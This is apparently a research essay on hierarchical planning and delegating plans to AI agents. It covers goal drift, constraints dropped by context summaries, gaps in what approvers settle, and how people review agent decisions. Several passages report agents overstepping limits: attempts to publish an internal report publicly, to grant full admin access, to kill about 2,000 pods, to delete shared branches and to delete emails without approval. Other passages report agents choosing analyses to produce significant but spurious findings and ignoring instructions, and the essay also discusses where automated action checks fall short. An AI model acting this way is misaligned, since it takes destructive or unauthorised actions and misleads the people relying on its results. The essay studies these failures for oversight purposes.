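V(a) is what the program gains or loses while it carries out subtask a, and C(p, a) is what it gains or loses afterwards while it finishes the larger task p. When a program learns to do the subtask well in isolation, it improves V without accounting for C.

Suppose a robot is in a room with two doors and has to reach a goal outside. The larger task is "reach the goal", its first subtask is "leave the room", and each step carries a penalty of one.

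| Door | Steps to leave the room, V | Steps from the door to the goal, C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The robot can leave the room fastest by the near door, which takes three steps instead of five. It then needs nine more, so the whole journey takes 12 steps, compared with nine through the far door. Dietterich calls a solution like this recursively optimal, which means that each subtask is solved as well as it can be, given how the program solves the subtasks beneath it. A hierarchically optimal solution is the best overall result that the division into subtasks allows, which here uses the far door.

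Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because it lets a program reuse what it learns. A robot that has learned the quickest way out of a room can use that route on any errand, but one that has learned the best exit for a particular goal has to learn again when the goal moves.

A designer can correct the robot by adding a penalty for using the near door. That door saves two steps inside the room but adds five outside it, so any penalty above two steps is enough. But the designer then has to know the distances beyond both doors, and the subtask was supposed to keep doors out of the higher level's planning. The designer could instead replace "leave the room" with two subtasks, one for each door, and the higher level would then choose between them.

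The robot in the example has done its subtask perfectly. So has the scheduler who puts every clinic on a weekday, because the scheduler's job involves staffing costs but not patients' lost wages.

### Planners and executors

Language models have replaced these two methods, since they can take on a subtask from a written instruction without separate trial and error for each one. Developers still divide the work between levels. A planner turns the overall objective into short written subgoals, and an executor chooses the actions that carry them out.

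*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used an arrangement of this kind to test whether agents can build video games from scratch. A lead agent read a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words and wrote a blueprint. An execution agent then gave each task in the blueprint to a separate subagent, an AI agent that works on one part of a larger job. After each task, the code was reviewed against that task's specification. The execution agent's starting instruction was to implement "the approved plan", although the process ran automatically from planning to playtesting.

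Bai and colleagues judged what each subagent did against the task it had received. That is the natural standard for a subagent that has seen little else, and it is much like the one Dayan and Hinton used. But this standard can't show whether the blueprint included the wrong task.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured how such a division breaks down. They ran planners and executors on grid puzzles, including Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck, and asked both agents to report the facts of the puzzle. The planner and executor contradicted each other about these facts at least once in 85.0% of the failed runs, while the executor departed from its subgoal in only 31.1%. Even among runs where the executor followed every subgoal, 82.9% contained a contradiction.

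The researchers also gave executors subgoals that were impossible to carry out as things stood. The sensible response is to hand the subgoal back to the planner. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so 0.4% of the time in its first reply, but 94.5% of the time once it had the relevant facts about the puzzle. Irrelevant text of the same length left the rate at 0.4%. So the model would give up a subgoal but usually failed to recognize that it should, just as Bratman's override needs something to trigger it.

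Part of the trouble came from working with images. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as planner and executor, contradicted each other at 41.6% of handovers when they worked from screenshots, but at only 2.5% when they worked from a written description. An office task that arrives as text may therefore go better. But an impossible subgoal is easier to catch than an achievable one that is poorly chosen, because the executor can find out from the puzzle itself that a box won't move. A screening target can be achievable and still be a poor way to save lives, and an executor can only notice that if it knows what the target was for.

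### Keeping to the goal and to the plan

The best recent evidence on a separate question, whether agents remember what they are working towards, is encouraging. Each game build took about 1,000 language model calls on average. Bai and colleagues divided every run into quarters, drew up to eight actions at random from each quarter, and had AI reviewers judge them on two measures. Goal retention is the share of actions that still served the task, including any approved changes to it. Plan adherence is the share that followed the plan the agent wrote before it began coding.

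Goal retention over full runs was between 96% and 100% for all four models. The table shows how two of them did on the largest tasks, quarter by quarter. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% throughout on both measures.

| | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol: served the goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol: followed the plan | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
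| Kimi K3: served the goal | 84.5% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Kimi K3: followed the plan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |

GPT-6.1 Sol left its plan more often towards the end, typically because the task had grown since it wrote the plan, but nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal. In most of its lapses, Kimi K3 broke a rule about how to work, such as by writing code when told only to plan.

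The reviewers were language models and saw about 8% of the actions. A second review agreed with the first on 92.3% of the goal judgments, but nearly every action got the same verdict, so even two careless reviewers would have agreed most of the time. The figures also measure faithfulness to a long specification with acceptance criteria, whereas the health service supplied one sentence.

The more closely an agent follows its plan, the more the early choices in that plan shape the later work. If an agent follows its own blueprint in more than nine actions out of ten, the choices it made there govern most of the next thousand steps. A heart-disease planner that scored 100% on both measures would apply the under-75 rule without exception for ten years.

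Agents don't always follow a plan that somebody else wrote. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which four older or smaller models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and check the fix. Nothing enforced it. Compliance varied by model and was 13% lower on a harder set of problems. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug. Reminding the models of the plan every five steps reduced violations and led to more fixed bugs.

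The plan influenced the work even when agents ignored parts of it. When the researchers deleted a stage that a model usually skipped, the model still fixed fewer bugs. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. A planner's bad subgoal can therefore do harm even if the executors follow it only loosely.

### What gets lost on the way down

Agents lose information over long runs, mostly the limits on how they should pursue the goal. When the record of a run grows too long for a model to read, the software around the model replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and coding agents and found that these summaries drop instructions about how to work and what not to touch six times more often than descriptions of what to build. When the researchers gave agents three rules to follow, about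 one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports a similar loss in natural coding sessions, where summaries kept at most 28.6% of users' side constraints, the conditions that should apply throughout a task. In the paper's example, an agent deletes ten emails without approval after a summary. A fairly simple remedy was to have a separate program copy the constraints into a list outside the summary. This preserved over 90% of them in three controlled tests, and agents then obeyed them more than 93% of the time.

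Agents can also fail to follow instructions when no summary is involved. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared the written instructions in 268 software projects with 6,541 changes that coding agents made there. Average compliance was 59.8% for the 2,053 instructions that the researchers could check. Agents followed some instructions every time and others never.

A health service might ask an AI to cut deaths from heart disease by a quarter without closing a rural hospital. Every summary passed down to the agents below would probably keep the target, because it states what the plan is meant to achieve, but the side constraint could be lost. The agents would still be pursuing the health service's goal, so a measure of goal retention might not detect the loss.

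### Subgoals that outlast their purpose

A subgoal can also keep shaping the work after the reason for it has gone. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this in a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Its instructions told it to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size, and then to return to the main goal and sell its high-emission shares.

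All four models, which date from 2024, drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely did so. Agents could drift by buying the wrong shares or by failing to sell the ones they already held, and failing to sell consistently accounted for more of the drift. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right shares after the switch but held on to more and more of the old ones. The researchers suspected that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, but had only suggestive evidence for this.

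Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025, this time with low emissions as the temporary aim and profit as the main one. They scored drift at each step as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

where S is the money in shares that suit the main goal, M the money in shares that don't, and T the total. An agent with 60% of its money in the right shares and 40% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.

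The newer models mostly recognised when the temporary phase had ended. But when they took over a run begun by the weaker GPT-4o mini, with a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero within ten steps. The others put each quarter's new money into profitable shares and left the old holdings alone, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. Each test had only ten runs, and a simulated fund with two opposed goals is much simpler than a real job.

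The heart-disease plan could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that after a few years the health service decides to count deaths at all ages, and the planner puts all new money into home nursing but keeps spending £30 million a year on screening. If the budget grows by £2 million a year, nursing will take ten years to rise from £10 million to the £30 million it would have received if deaths at all ages had counted from the start. During those ten years the planner would have the right goal, but the old subgoal would still control most of the budget.

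Similar cases have occurred in real work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that its AI model Claude attempted inside the company. An automated check that reviews each action before it runs blocked all three.

In one case, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Presumably the upload was meant to let colleagues read the report, and the internal drive would have kept it inside the company. Publishing it would have completed the subgoal of uploading the report but defeated the reason for choosing that drive. In Bratman's terms, the filter let through any option that put the report online, because nothing in it required the report to stay private.

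In another case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. That role would have let the person see the bills, but Claude didn't keep to the request's limit on how to provide that access.

The third case was the most destructive. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of the processors the company was using to train models. Anthropic doesn't explain what the session was for, so it's harder to tell whether a subgoal had outlived its purpose or Claude had misjudged the effects of its commands.

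Anthropic chose these examples to recommend a product, and they don't show how often such things happen. A person might not have stopped them either, since users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Such cases also don't always begin with an assigned task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test pursued an aim that nobody had approved.

The automated check mainly screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It stopped the billing request because the role Claude chose went far beyond what the person had asked for. A planner that decides to count only deaths before 75 deletes nothing, sends nothing outside the health service and breaks no explicit limit in its instruction, so nothing in that decision would trigger this kind of check.

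## How much of the result is settled when the top of a plan is approved?

If no automated check catches a choice like the under-75 counting rule, only the people who approve the plan can stop it. They usually see just the upper part of a plan, either because the planner hasn't filled in the rest yet or because the rest is too long to read. How much their approval settles depends on how much the finished plans could still differ.

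### What people accept when they approve an unfinished plan

An unfinished plan can be completed in many ways. Someone who approves it and leaves the rest to the planner accepts every possible completion in advance, because the planner may carry out any of them.

Write R(P) for the set of completions of an approved plan P, and V(x) for how good the approver would think completion x was if she understood it fully. Her approval leaves open the difference between the best completion and the worst:

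gap(P) = max V(x) − min V(x), over all x in R(P)

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to plan her journey to San Francisco airport. She would give the train 80 points out of 100, a taxi 60 because it costs more, and driving 10 because her husband needs the car, which would be parked at the airport for a week. If she approves "get to the airport", the gap between the best and worst options left to the assistant is 70 points. If she approves "get to the airport without taking the car", the gap is 20, so the four extra words settle 50 of the 70 points. If she had ruled out taxis instead, the gap would still be 70, because the train and the car would both remain.

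Adding detail to an approved plan can never widen the gap between its best and worst completions, since it removes completions and adds none. But the number of decisions people have approved is a poor guide to how much of the result they have settled. A board could approve a hundred decisions like ruling out taxis and still leave both the best and worst completions possible.

The gap also covers completions that no sensible planner would choose, such as going to the airport by way of Los Angeles. It therefore measures how much the approver has entrusted to the planner, and she may have entrusted a lot to a planner who deserves that trust. To estimate how much the results are likely to vary, we need an assumption about how the planner chooses.

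### Why a goal leaves so much open

Early planning programs treated a goal as a condition that a finished plan either meets or doesn't. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argued that such a goal gives a planner no basis for choosing among plans that achieve it, and no guidance when no plan does. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The outcomes in which it has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how good they are and whether the monkey slipped on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas, but a planner that considered only the goal would accept any of them.

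Wellman and Doyle define a goal by comparing outcomes that differ in nothing else. If g stands for the condition and c for everything else about the outcome, then g is a goal when

(g, c) ≿ (not g, c) for every c

where ≿ means "at least as good as". Being at the airport is a goal for the woman if, with everything else the same, she would rather be there than not. The train and the taxi both get her there but differ in price, so this goal doesn't rank them.

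As more goals are listed, Wellman and Doyle's rule can rank a smaller share of the possible outcomes against each other. The rule ranks one outcome above another only if the first meets every goal that the second meets and the two are otherwise the same. With two goals, there are four combinations of goals met and unmet, and the rule ranks five of the six possible pairs. It can't compare an outcome that meets only the first goal with one that meets only the second. With five goals it ranks 211 of the 496 pairs, or 43%, and with ten it ranks 11%. An outcome that meets all ten goals still ranks highest, so the difficulty starts when a fixed budget can't cover them all.

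A subgoal can be something the approver doesn't want on its own. Wellman and Doyle show that when two conditions together make up a goal, neither has to be a goal by itself. For example, a family may want the old kitchen removed and a new one installed, but not the old one removed and nothing put in its place. Approving the goal doesn't mean they have approved each subgoal as a place to stop, which matters if the money runs out halfway.

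Goals can determine a single choice only if someone also specifies how much each goal matters compared with the others. The health service's instruction on heart disease gave no relative weights to deaths at different ages.

A good planner may narrow the range by guessing at unstated wishes, such as the woman's wish not to be without the car for a week. But she hasn't approved that narrowing, so it is only as reliable as the planner's guess.

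### A guarantee that the plan can be finished

Settling the main steps first saves a planning program work only if it can fill in the details afterwards. Bacchus and Yang (1991) named this condition in *The Downward Refinement Property*. The property holds if, whenever a complete solution exists, the planner can refine every high-level solution into a complete one without changing the higher level.

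A longer paper by Bacchus and Yang, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, describes the search as a tree. Each point is a whole plan at some level of detail, and the branches below it lead to every way of refining that plan by one more level. The fully detailed plans are at the ends of the branches. If the property holds, at least one branch below every sound plan leads to another sound plan, so the planner can always keep going down.

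A planner needs only one branch to finish. For an approver, the property guarantees only that R(P) isn't empty. R(P) may contain one completion or a million, they may differ enormously, and the property doesn't determine which one the planner picks. A board that asks whether a plan is feasible and gets a well-founded yes has learned nothing about the gap.

According to Bacchus and Yang, even this guarantee is often unavailable, because the property is a strong requirement that problems in practice don't often meet. They model the failures with a probability p that the planner can refine a given plan by one more level, and the property holds when p is 1. When p is lower, the planner may find several levels down that no branch works and have to go back up and change something it had already settled. In their experiments, planning by levels sometimes took more work than planning without levels.

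If people have approved the upper part of the plan, a planner with authority over only the details would have to return to them for a new decision before changing that part. It might instead stretch the approved wording until some completion fits it.

### A planner on the approver's side

The computer scientists Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe found that the property always holds if a planning program has true descriptions of its high-level steps. Russell (2012) explains this in his keynote talk *Life*. One of his examples is the step "go to San Francisco airport", which a planner might refine into walking to the station and taking the train. Each description gives the step's reachable set, meaning every situation that some way of carrying out the step would produce. Any high-level plan that the program judges successful from these descriptions can then be completed successfully.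 The descriptions also save a lot of searching. On a warehouse puzzle whose solution took 90 steps, planners without them hadn't finished after 10,000 seconds.

In this approach, a plan counts as successful if at least one situation in its reachable set meets the goal. Russell calls the approach "angelic" because the agent, rather than nature or an adversary, will choose which situation comes about. If an adversary filled in the details, the plan would be safe only if every situation in the set met the goal. In the woman's case, an angel would choose the train, worth 80 points, and an adversary would choose the car, worth 10. The gap is therefore a plan's value when an angel fills in the details minus its value when an adversary does.

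The angelic assumption is reasonable for the programs that Marthi, Russell and Wolfe had in mind, because a single agent has the goal, makes the plan and fills it in. Someone who decides on Monday to fly on Friday can wait until Friday to choose between the train and a taxi to the airport, because she will still be the one choosing. When people approve a plan and an AI fills it in, the assumption becomes a claim that the AI will make the choices the approvers would have made.

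That claim can be false even if the planner isn't hostile. Suppose the assistant ranks journeys by arrival time alone, and driving is ten minutes faster than the train. It will choose the car, the worst completion for the woman, even though it was trying to help. A planner that pursues only the bare goal ranks all completions equally, so she gets whichever one its search finds first.

The researchers' notation separates a step's certain effects from its possible ones. Going to the airport certainly gets the traveller there, and it may also leave her car there. A summary that listed only the certain effects would hide the problem with the car.

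### How much the lower levels matter

The gap could be large in principle but matter little in practice if choices far down in a plan barely affect the result, and Russell gives good reasons to think this is often the case. He estimates that a human life consists of about 20 trillion actions (640 muscles, each acting ten times a second for 100 years) and that a trip to a conference takes about three billion. Nobody deliberates over these one by one. Once a speaker has decided to say "tongue", for example, how she moves her tongue to make the "t" doesn't depend on anything else she is doing. Russell holds that high-level decisions have a large and reasonably predictable effect on how well things go. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a doctoral thesis from his university, describes earning a PhD as millions of actions such as striking a key, and points out that somebody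 eventually has to determine each one.

However, low-level choices greatly outnumber high-level ones, and many small effects can add up to a large one. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates when this happens.

Suppose a plan has seven levels below the stated goal. Level 1 has one choice, and each choice has five directly below it, so level 2 has five choices, level 3 has 25, and level 7 has 15,625. The top three levels contain 31 of the plan's 19,531 choices, so an approver who settles those levels has settled 0.16% of the choices.

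From the approver's point of view, each choice could turn out in various ways and move the result up or down. Variance, the average squared distance of the result from its mean, measures how much it moves. Let the choice at level 1 contribute one unit of variance, and let every other choice contribute r times as much as the choice above it, where r is less than 1. Each choice at level k then contributes r^(k−1), and there are 5^(k−1) choices at that level. The variances of independent choices add up, so the whole of level k contributes

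5^(k−1) × r^(k−1) = (5r)^(k−1)

and the top three levels account for this share of the total:

(1 + 5r + (5r)²) / (1 + 5r + (5r)² + … + (5r)⁶)

If r is 0.1, the seven levels contribute 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.063, 0.031 and 0.016. The top three account for 1.75 of the total 1.98, or 88%. An approver who settles the 31 choices in those levels has settled most of the result, and the division of labour looks sensible. If r is 0.3, the levels contribute 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.38, 5.06, 7.59 and 11.39, and the top three account for 4.75 of the total 32.17, or 15%.

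These two values of r are closer than they look, because r compares variances, which are squared quantities. A choice typically moves the result about a third as far as the choice above it when r is 0.1, and slightly more than half as far when r is 0.3. Few approvers could tell which of these better described the plan they were reviewing.

The threshold is r = 0.2, where 5r equals 1. Each step down multiplies the number of choices by five and the variance of each choice by r, so at the threshold every level contributes equally to the total variance, and the top three levels out of seven account for 43% of it. Below the threshold, the length of the plan hardly matters. When r is 0.1, for example, the top three levels account for at least 87.5% of the variance however many levels lie beneath them. Above the threshold, their share shrinks as plans get longer. When r is 0.3, it falls from 15%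 in a plan with seven levels to 4% in a plan with ten.

When r is above the threshold, reading further down the plan doesn't help much either. If r is 0.3, an approver who settled the top six of the seven levels would make 3,906 decisions but settle only 65% of the variance.

### When many choices lean the same way

Independence is a fair assumption when thousands of people each fill in a small part of the plan according to their own habits, because their deviations partly cancel out. When one AI planner fills in all of it, it may answer similar questions in similar ways, such as by always preferring the option with the cleaner records. In the extreme case, all the choices on a level push the result in the same direction. The distances then add up, rather than the variances, so level k contributes

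(5^(k−1))² × r^(k−1) = (25r)^(k−1)

When r is 0.1, each choice at level 7 moves the result a thousandth as far as the choice at level 1. If the 15,625 choices at level 7 are independent, together they typically move it about an eighth as far as the top choice. If they all lean the same way, they move it more than 15 times as far. When choices within each level lean the same way instead of being independent, the top three levels' share of the variance falls from 88% to 2.4%, and the threshold for r drops from 0.2 to 0.04.

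A very slight lean shared by the choices on a level also has a large effect. If any two of them have a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing a few choices, the variance of a level with n choices is 1 + 0.01 × (n − 1) times what it would be if they were independent. That multiplies the contribution of the 15,625 choices at the bottom by 157, but that of the five choices at level 2 by only 1.04.

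| r | Top three levels' share if choices are independent | If choices on a level have a correlation of 0.01 | If all choices on a level lean the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 30% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

A common lean can be good or bad. If the planner leans towards what the approver wants, thousands of small choices all improve the result, as they would under the angelic assumption. The model counts the lean as variance because the approver doesn't know its direction. An approver who had worked with the same planner for years would have a better idea of it, and so would face less uncertainty than the table shows.

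The model also gives every choice on a level the same weight, although in real plans some matter more than others. If one of the 125 choices at level 4 mattered as much as the choice at level 1, as a counting rule might, the top three levels' share at an r of 0.1 would fall from 88% to 59%. The model assumes that effects add up, but a clinic's opening hours matter only if the plan includes clinics. The value of r probably also varies between kinds of plan. It may be small for a bridge, where most choices after the main design change little, and large for a social programme, where details determine who takes part.

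### What 73 research teams made of one question

Nobody can measure r directly in a real plan, but researchers have measured how much results differ when people share a question and its data and make all the other choices themselves. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. All the teams received immigration figures for the 31 countries with usable data and the same international survey, which asked people in six questions what their governments should provide, such as jobs, pensions and health care. In effect, the organisers fixed the top of a plan and let the teams fill in the rest. The teams had to submit their analysis plans before running them, and everyone who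 finished became a co-author whatever they found, which removed the usual reward for a striking result.

The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models, no two of them identical. A little more than half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A quarter were negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions in all, because some drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12.

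Breznau and colleagues then tried to trace the differences to particular decisions. They catalogued 166 of these and tested whether the 107 shared by at least three teams could explain the results. The decisions about research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most another 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues attribute most of the variation to choices so small that researchers often don't notice making them. If they're right, someone who approved every catalogued decision a team made would still have settled very little of the team's result.

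A simulation in the same paper suggests another explanation. The researchers ran 2,304 versions of the analysis that differed only in 23 decisions, but those decisions explained only about 16% of the variance in the results. Presumably, most of the variation came from how the choices combined. That undermines the layered model's assumption that effects simply add up. It also makes an approver's task harder, because she couldn't judge one decision without knowing the others.

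In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, the sociologist Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one. "Immigration" could mean the share of foreigners in a population or the yearly change in that share, and "support for social policies" the answers to any of six questions. He thinks it would have been remarkable if the results hadn't varied. He adds that most estimates lie in a narrow range around zero, in line with the earlier study the teams first reproduced, and that much of the variation occurs within individual teams' results.

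Engzell's explanation of why the teams diverged is persuasive, but it makes the study more relevant to long plans. The one-sentence question turned out to contain several questions, and each team picked among them, as a planner has to do with a loosely worded goal. His remark about the narrow range of results is a stronger objection, because if most of the answers amount to "little or no effect", a government would probably act in much the same way whichever team it had hired.

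Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variance, and that this was enough for teams to draw opposing conclusions. Readers usually take away a single conclusion from a study. Breznau and Rinke agree that a more precise question might reduce the divergence, but say nobody yet has the evidence to know by how much.

Part of the disagreement also arose after the statistical work, because teams with similar results could interpret them differently. The share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

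### The same question for AI agents

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same hypothesis and data to two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent did the job 20 times from start to finish, with no human help and no memory of its earlier runs. The researchers compared these runs with 20 of the original 73 teams, drawn at random.

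The agents made different choices from the human teams. The researchers coded every model on 174 decisions and compared about 857,000 pairs of models from different groups, and no pair agreed on all of them. The results were much more alike than the decisions.

| | 20 human teams | Claude Code, 20 runs | Codex, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Indistinguishable from zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
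| Negative, as the hypothesis predicts | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

The agents' estimates didn't differ significantly from the human ones on four of the six survey questions (jobs, unemployment, income differences and old age), except for Codex's on old age. The clearest disagreement was on a scale that combines the questions, where both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction. Claude Code concluded in two of its 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis, and Codex did so in three.

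This is good evidence against the fear that AI agents fill the gaps in a research plan in alien ways and reach results people never would. But the agreement is between distributions of estimates. Codex's estimates were spread out much like the human ones, so someone who commissioned a single analysis would have faced about the same uncertainty whether she hired a human team or used Codex.

Data analysis may also be an easier test than policy. If immigration hardly affects these attitudes, most reasonable methods will find hardly any effect. But no such fact would lead different planners to the same split of a health budget between the old and the middle-aged.

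The agents did tend to make similar choices, which is the risk described in the layered model. Alizadeh and colleagues measured the similarity of two models as the share of all their coded decisions that appeared in both. The typical figure was 0.70 for two Codex models, compared with about 0.45 for two human ones. Claude Code's standard approach was to put both measures of immigration into the same model as its main test, which none of the 342 human models did. Claude Code included Eastern European countries in 10% of its runs and Codex in 5%, while 25% of the human teams included them. These habits hardly changed the estimates here, but they could matter a great deal for a question on which Eastern Europe differs from the West.

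The researchers also tried to push the agents towards an answer. In one version, the instructions began by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Both agents changed their methods, but their average estimates barely moved. Among the human teams, those most opposed to immigration had reported slightly more negative effects than neutral teams. The agents' stable estimates again suggest that many of their lower-level choices had little effect on the result.

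Another version told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates changed little, with the share of significant negative ones rising from 18.7% to 26.0%, within the margin of error. But the number of its runs that concluded in support of the hypothesis rose from two to 18 out of 20. For Codex, that number rose only from three to five.

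Most of the change in Claude Code's conclusions came from what it left out of its plans. Normally, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of the six questions showed a significant negative effect. When it was instructed to favour the hypothesis, only eight of 20 plans had such a rule, and at least ten of the 12 without one led to the conclusion that the hypothesis was supported.

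The agent was following its instructions, so it didn't substitute an end of its own. The experiment still shows how much can depend on a single low-level rule. One set of runs mostly rejected the hypothesis and the other mostly supported it, but someone who checked the question, data, methods and estimates would have found only modest differences between the two sets. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one agent working on one question, and Codex mostly resisted the same instruction.

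Agents can also choose their analysis according to how the results look, even when nobody tells them which answer to favour. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four recent agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A properly run test would report a significant effect about 5% of the time. The agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. Asking for something compelling encourages this, but it isn't an unusual request from a busy researcher.

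Gunsilius and colleagues measured how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depended on the results by resetting the agent and rerunning it on many subsamples of the same data. They calculated how often the agent chose its original analysis when that analysis looked favourable, and divided this by how often it chose that analysis overall. The ratio, λ, is 1 for an agent that ignores the results.

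The correction follows from Bayes' rule. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect, so when there is none, a sound test gives a p-value of t or less in a fraction t of cases. Among the cases in which the agent chose to report that test, the fraction is λ × t. If λ is 2.42, a p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07, and most researchers would no longer call the result significant.

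On the immigration data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to restrain its own search. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. The bias toward such results therefore differs between agents and between tasks, and an agent's own account of its method doesn't reliably reveal it.

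Rerunning an agent is easier than recruiting 73 research teams, so an approver could estimate part of the gap by having an AI planner complete the same approved outline 20 times and comparing the finished plans. But if all 20 plans involved leaving the car at the airport, their similarity would be reassuring, and she would not learn from them about the option of taking the train.

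## How well do people review the plans and choices of AI agents?

An approver who knows that a plan leaves a lot open can still check the agent's lower-level choices, or stop the agent when it makes a bad one. People who work with AI agents get many chances to do this, because an agent may show them a plan, ask permission for individual steps and hand back finished work. Most of the evidence on how people use these chances comes from programming.

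### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified them as planning or execution decisions, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and in what language, and which commands to run.

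On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The researchers conclude that people decide what to build and the agent decides how, which is almost exactly the proposed division of labour.

In a typical session, the user wrote about four messages, and each led to around ten actions by Claude, or roughly 40 in total. In about 2% of sessions, the average was more than 100 actions per message. Claude took about eight actions per message when the user made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

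The model also rated how well each user understood the task. Messages from users it rated as experts set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. It counted a session as a "verified success" if it judged that the user had succeeded and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. So people who know their subject seem to hand over more work at once and still get better results. But the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and users may look more expert because their sessions went smoothly.

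The decision shares have limits too. Anthropic's classifiers agreed with a stronger model on the majority of sessions, but they may have disagreed on many others. The sessions were often too long and complex for human labels to settle which was right. The study also leaves out unattended use, in which someone gives Claude Code a single instruction and lets it run, or builds it into another program. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Nobody makes later decisions in such runs, so Claude's share of the planning is presumably higher.

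### When an execution decision settles what the goal was

The 70% figure supports the division of labour only if execution decisions include no choices about ends. Under Anthropic's definitions, the under-75 counting rule in the heart-disease plan would be a planning decision, because it settles what counts as done. But in a coding session, the same rule could be one line that drops the records of anyone aged 75 or over, and choosing what code to write is execution. The study can't show whether "what to do" can be separated from "how to do it", because its two categories assume that it can.

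Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two cases, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent acted on an ambiguous request. One user asked it to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Choosing which command to run is an execution decision, but in choosing these commands the agent also decided what "old branches" and "my job" meant.

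Technical choices can do the same. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a software engineer who worried that an AI told to "use a database" would pick Postgres, a powerful system that he thought would be a nightmare to maintain on his project. He would expect a human colleague to choose something simpler, such as Firebase. The choice trades power against ease of maintenance, and the instruction doesn't specify how much of either he wants.

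The shares also give trivial and decisive decisions equal weight. Suppose a session contains ten planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, and Claude makes the average share of each, which is three planning decisions and 32 execution decisions. If every planning decision and one in ten execution decisions help set the ends, the session contains 14 decisions about ends, and Claude makes about six of them, or 44%. If one in four execution decisions help set the ends, Claude's share is 55%. Nobody has measured how many execution decisions actually do so. Even on Anthropic's categories, Claude makes about 30% of the decisions about what to do and what counts as done.

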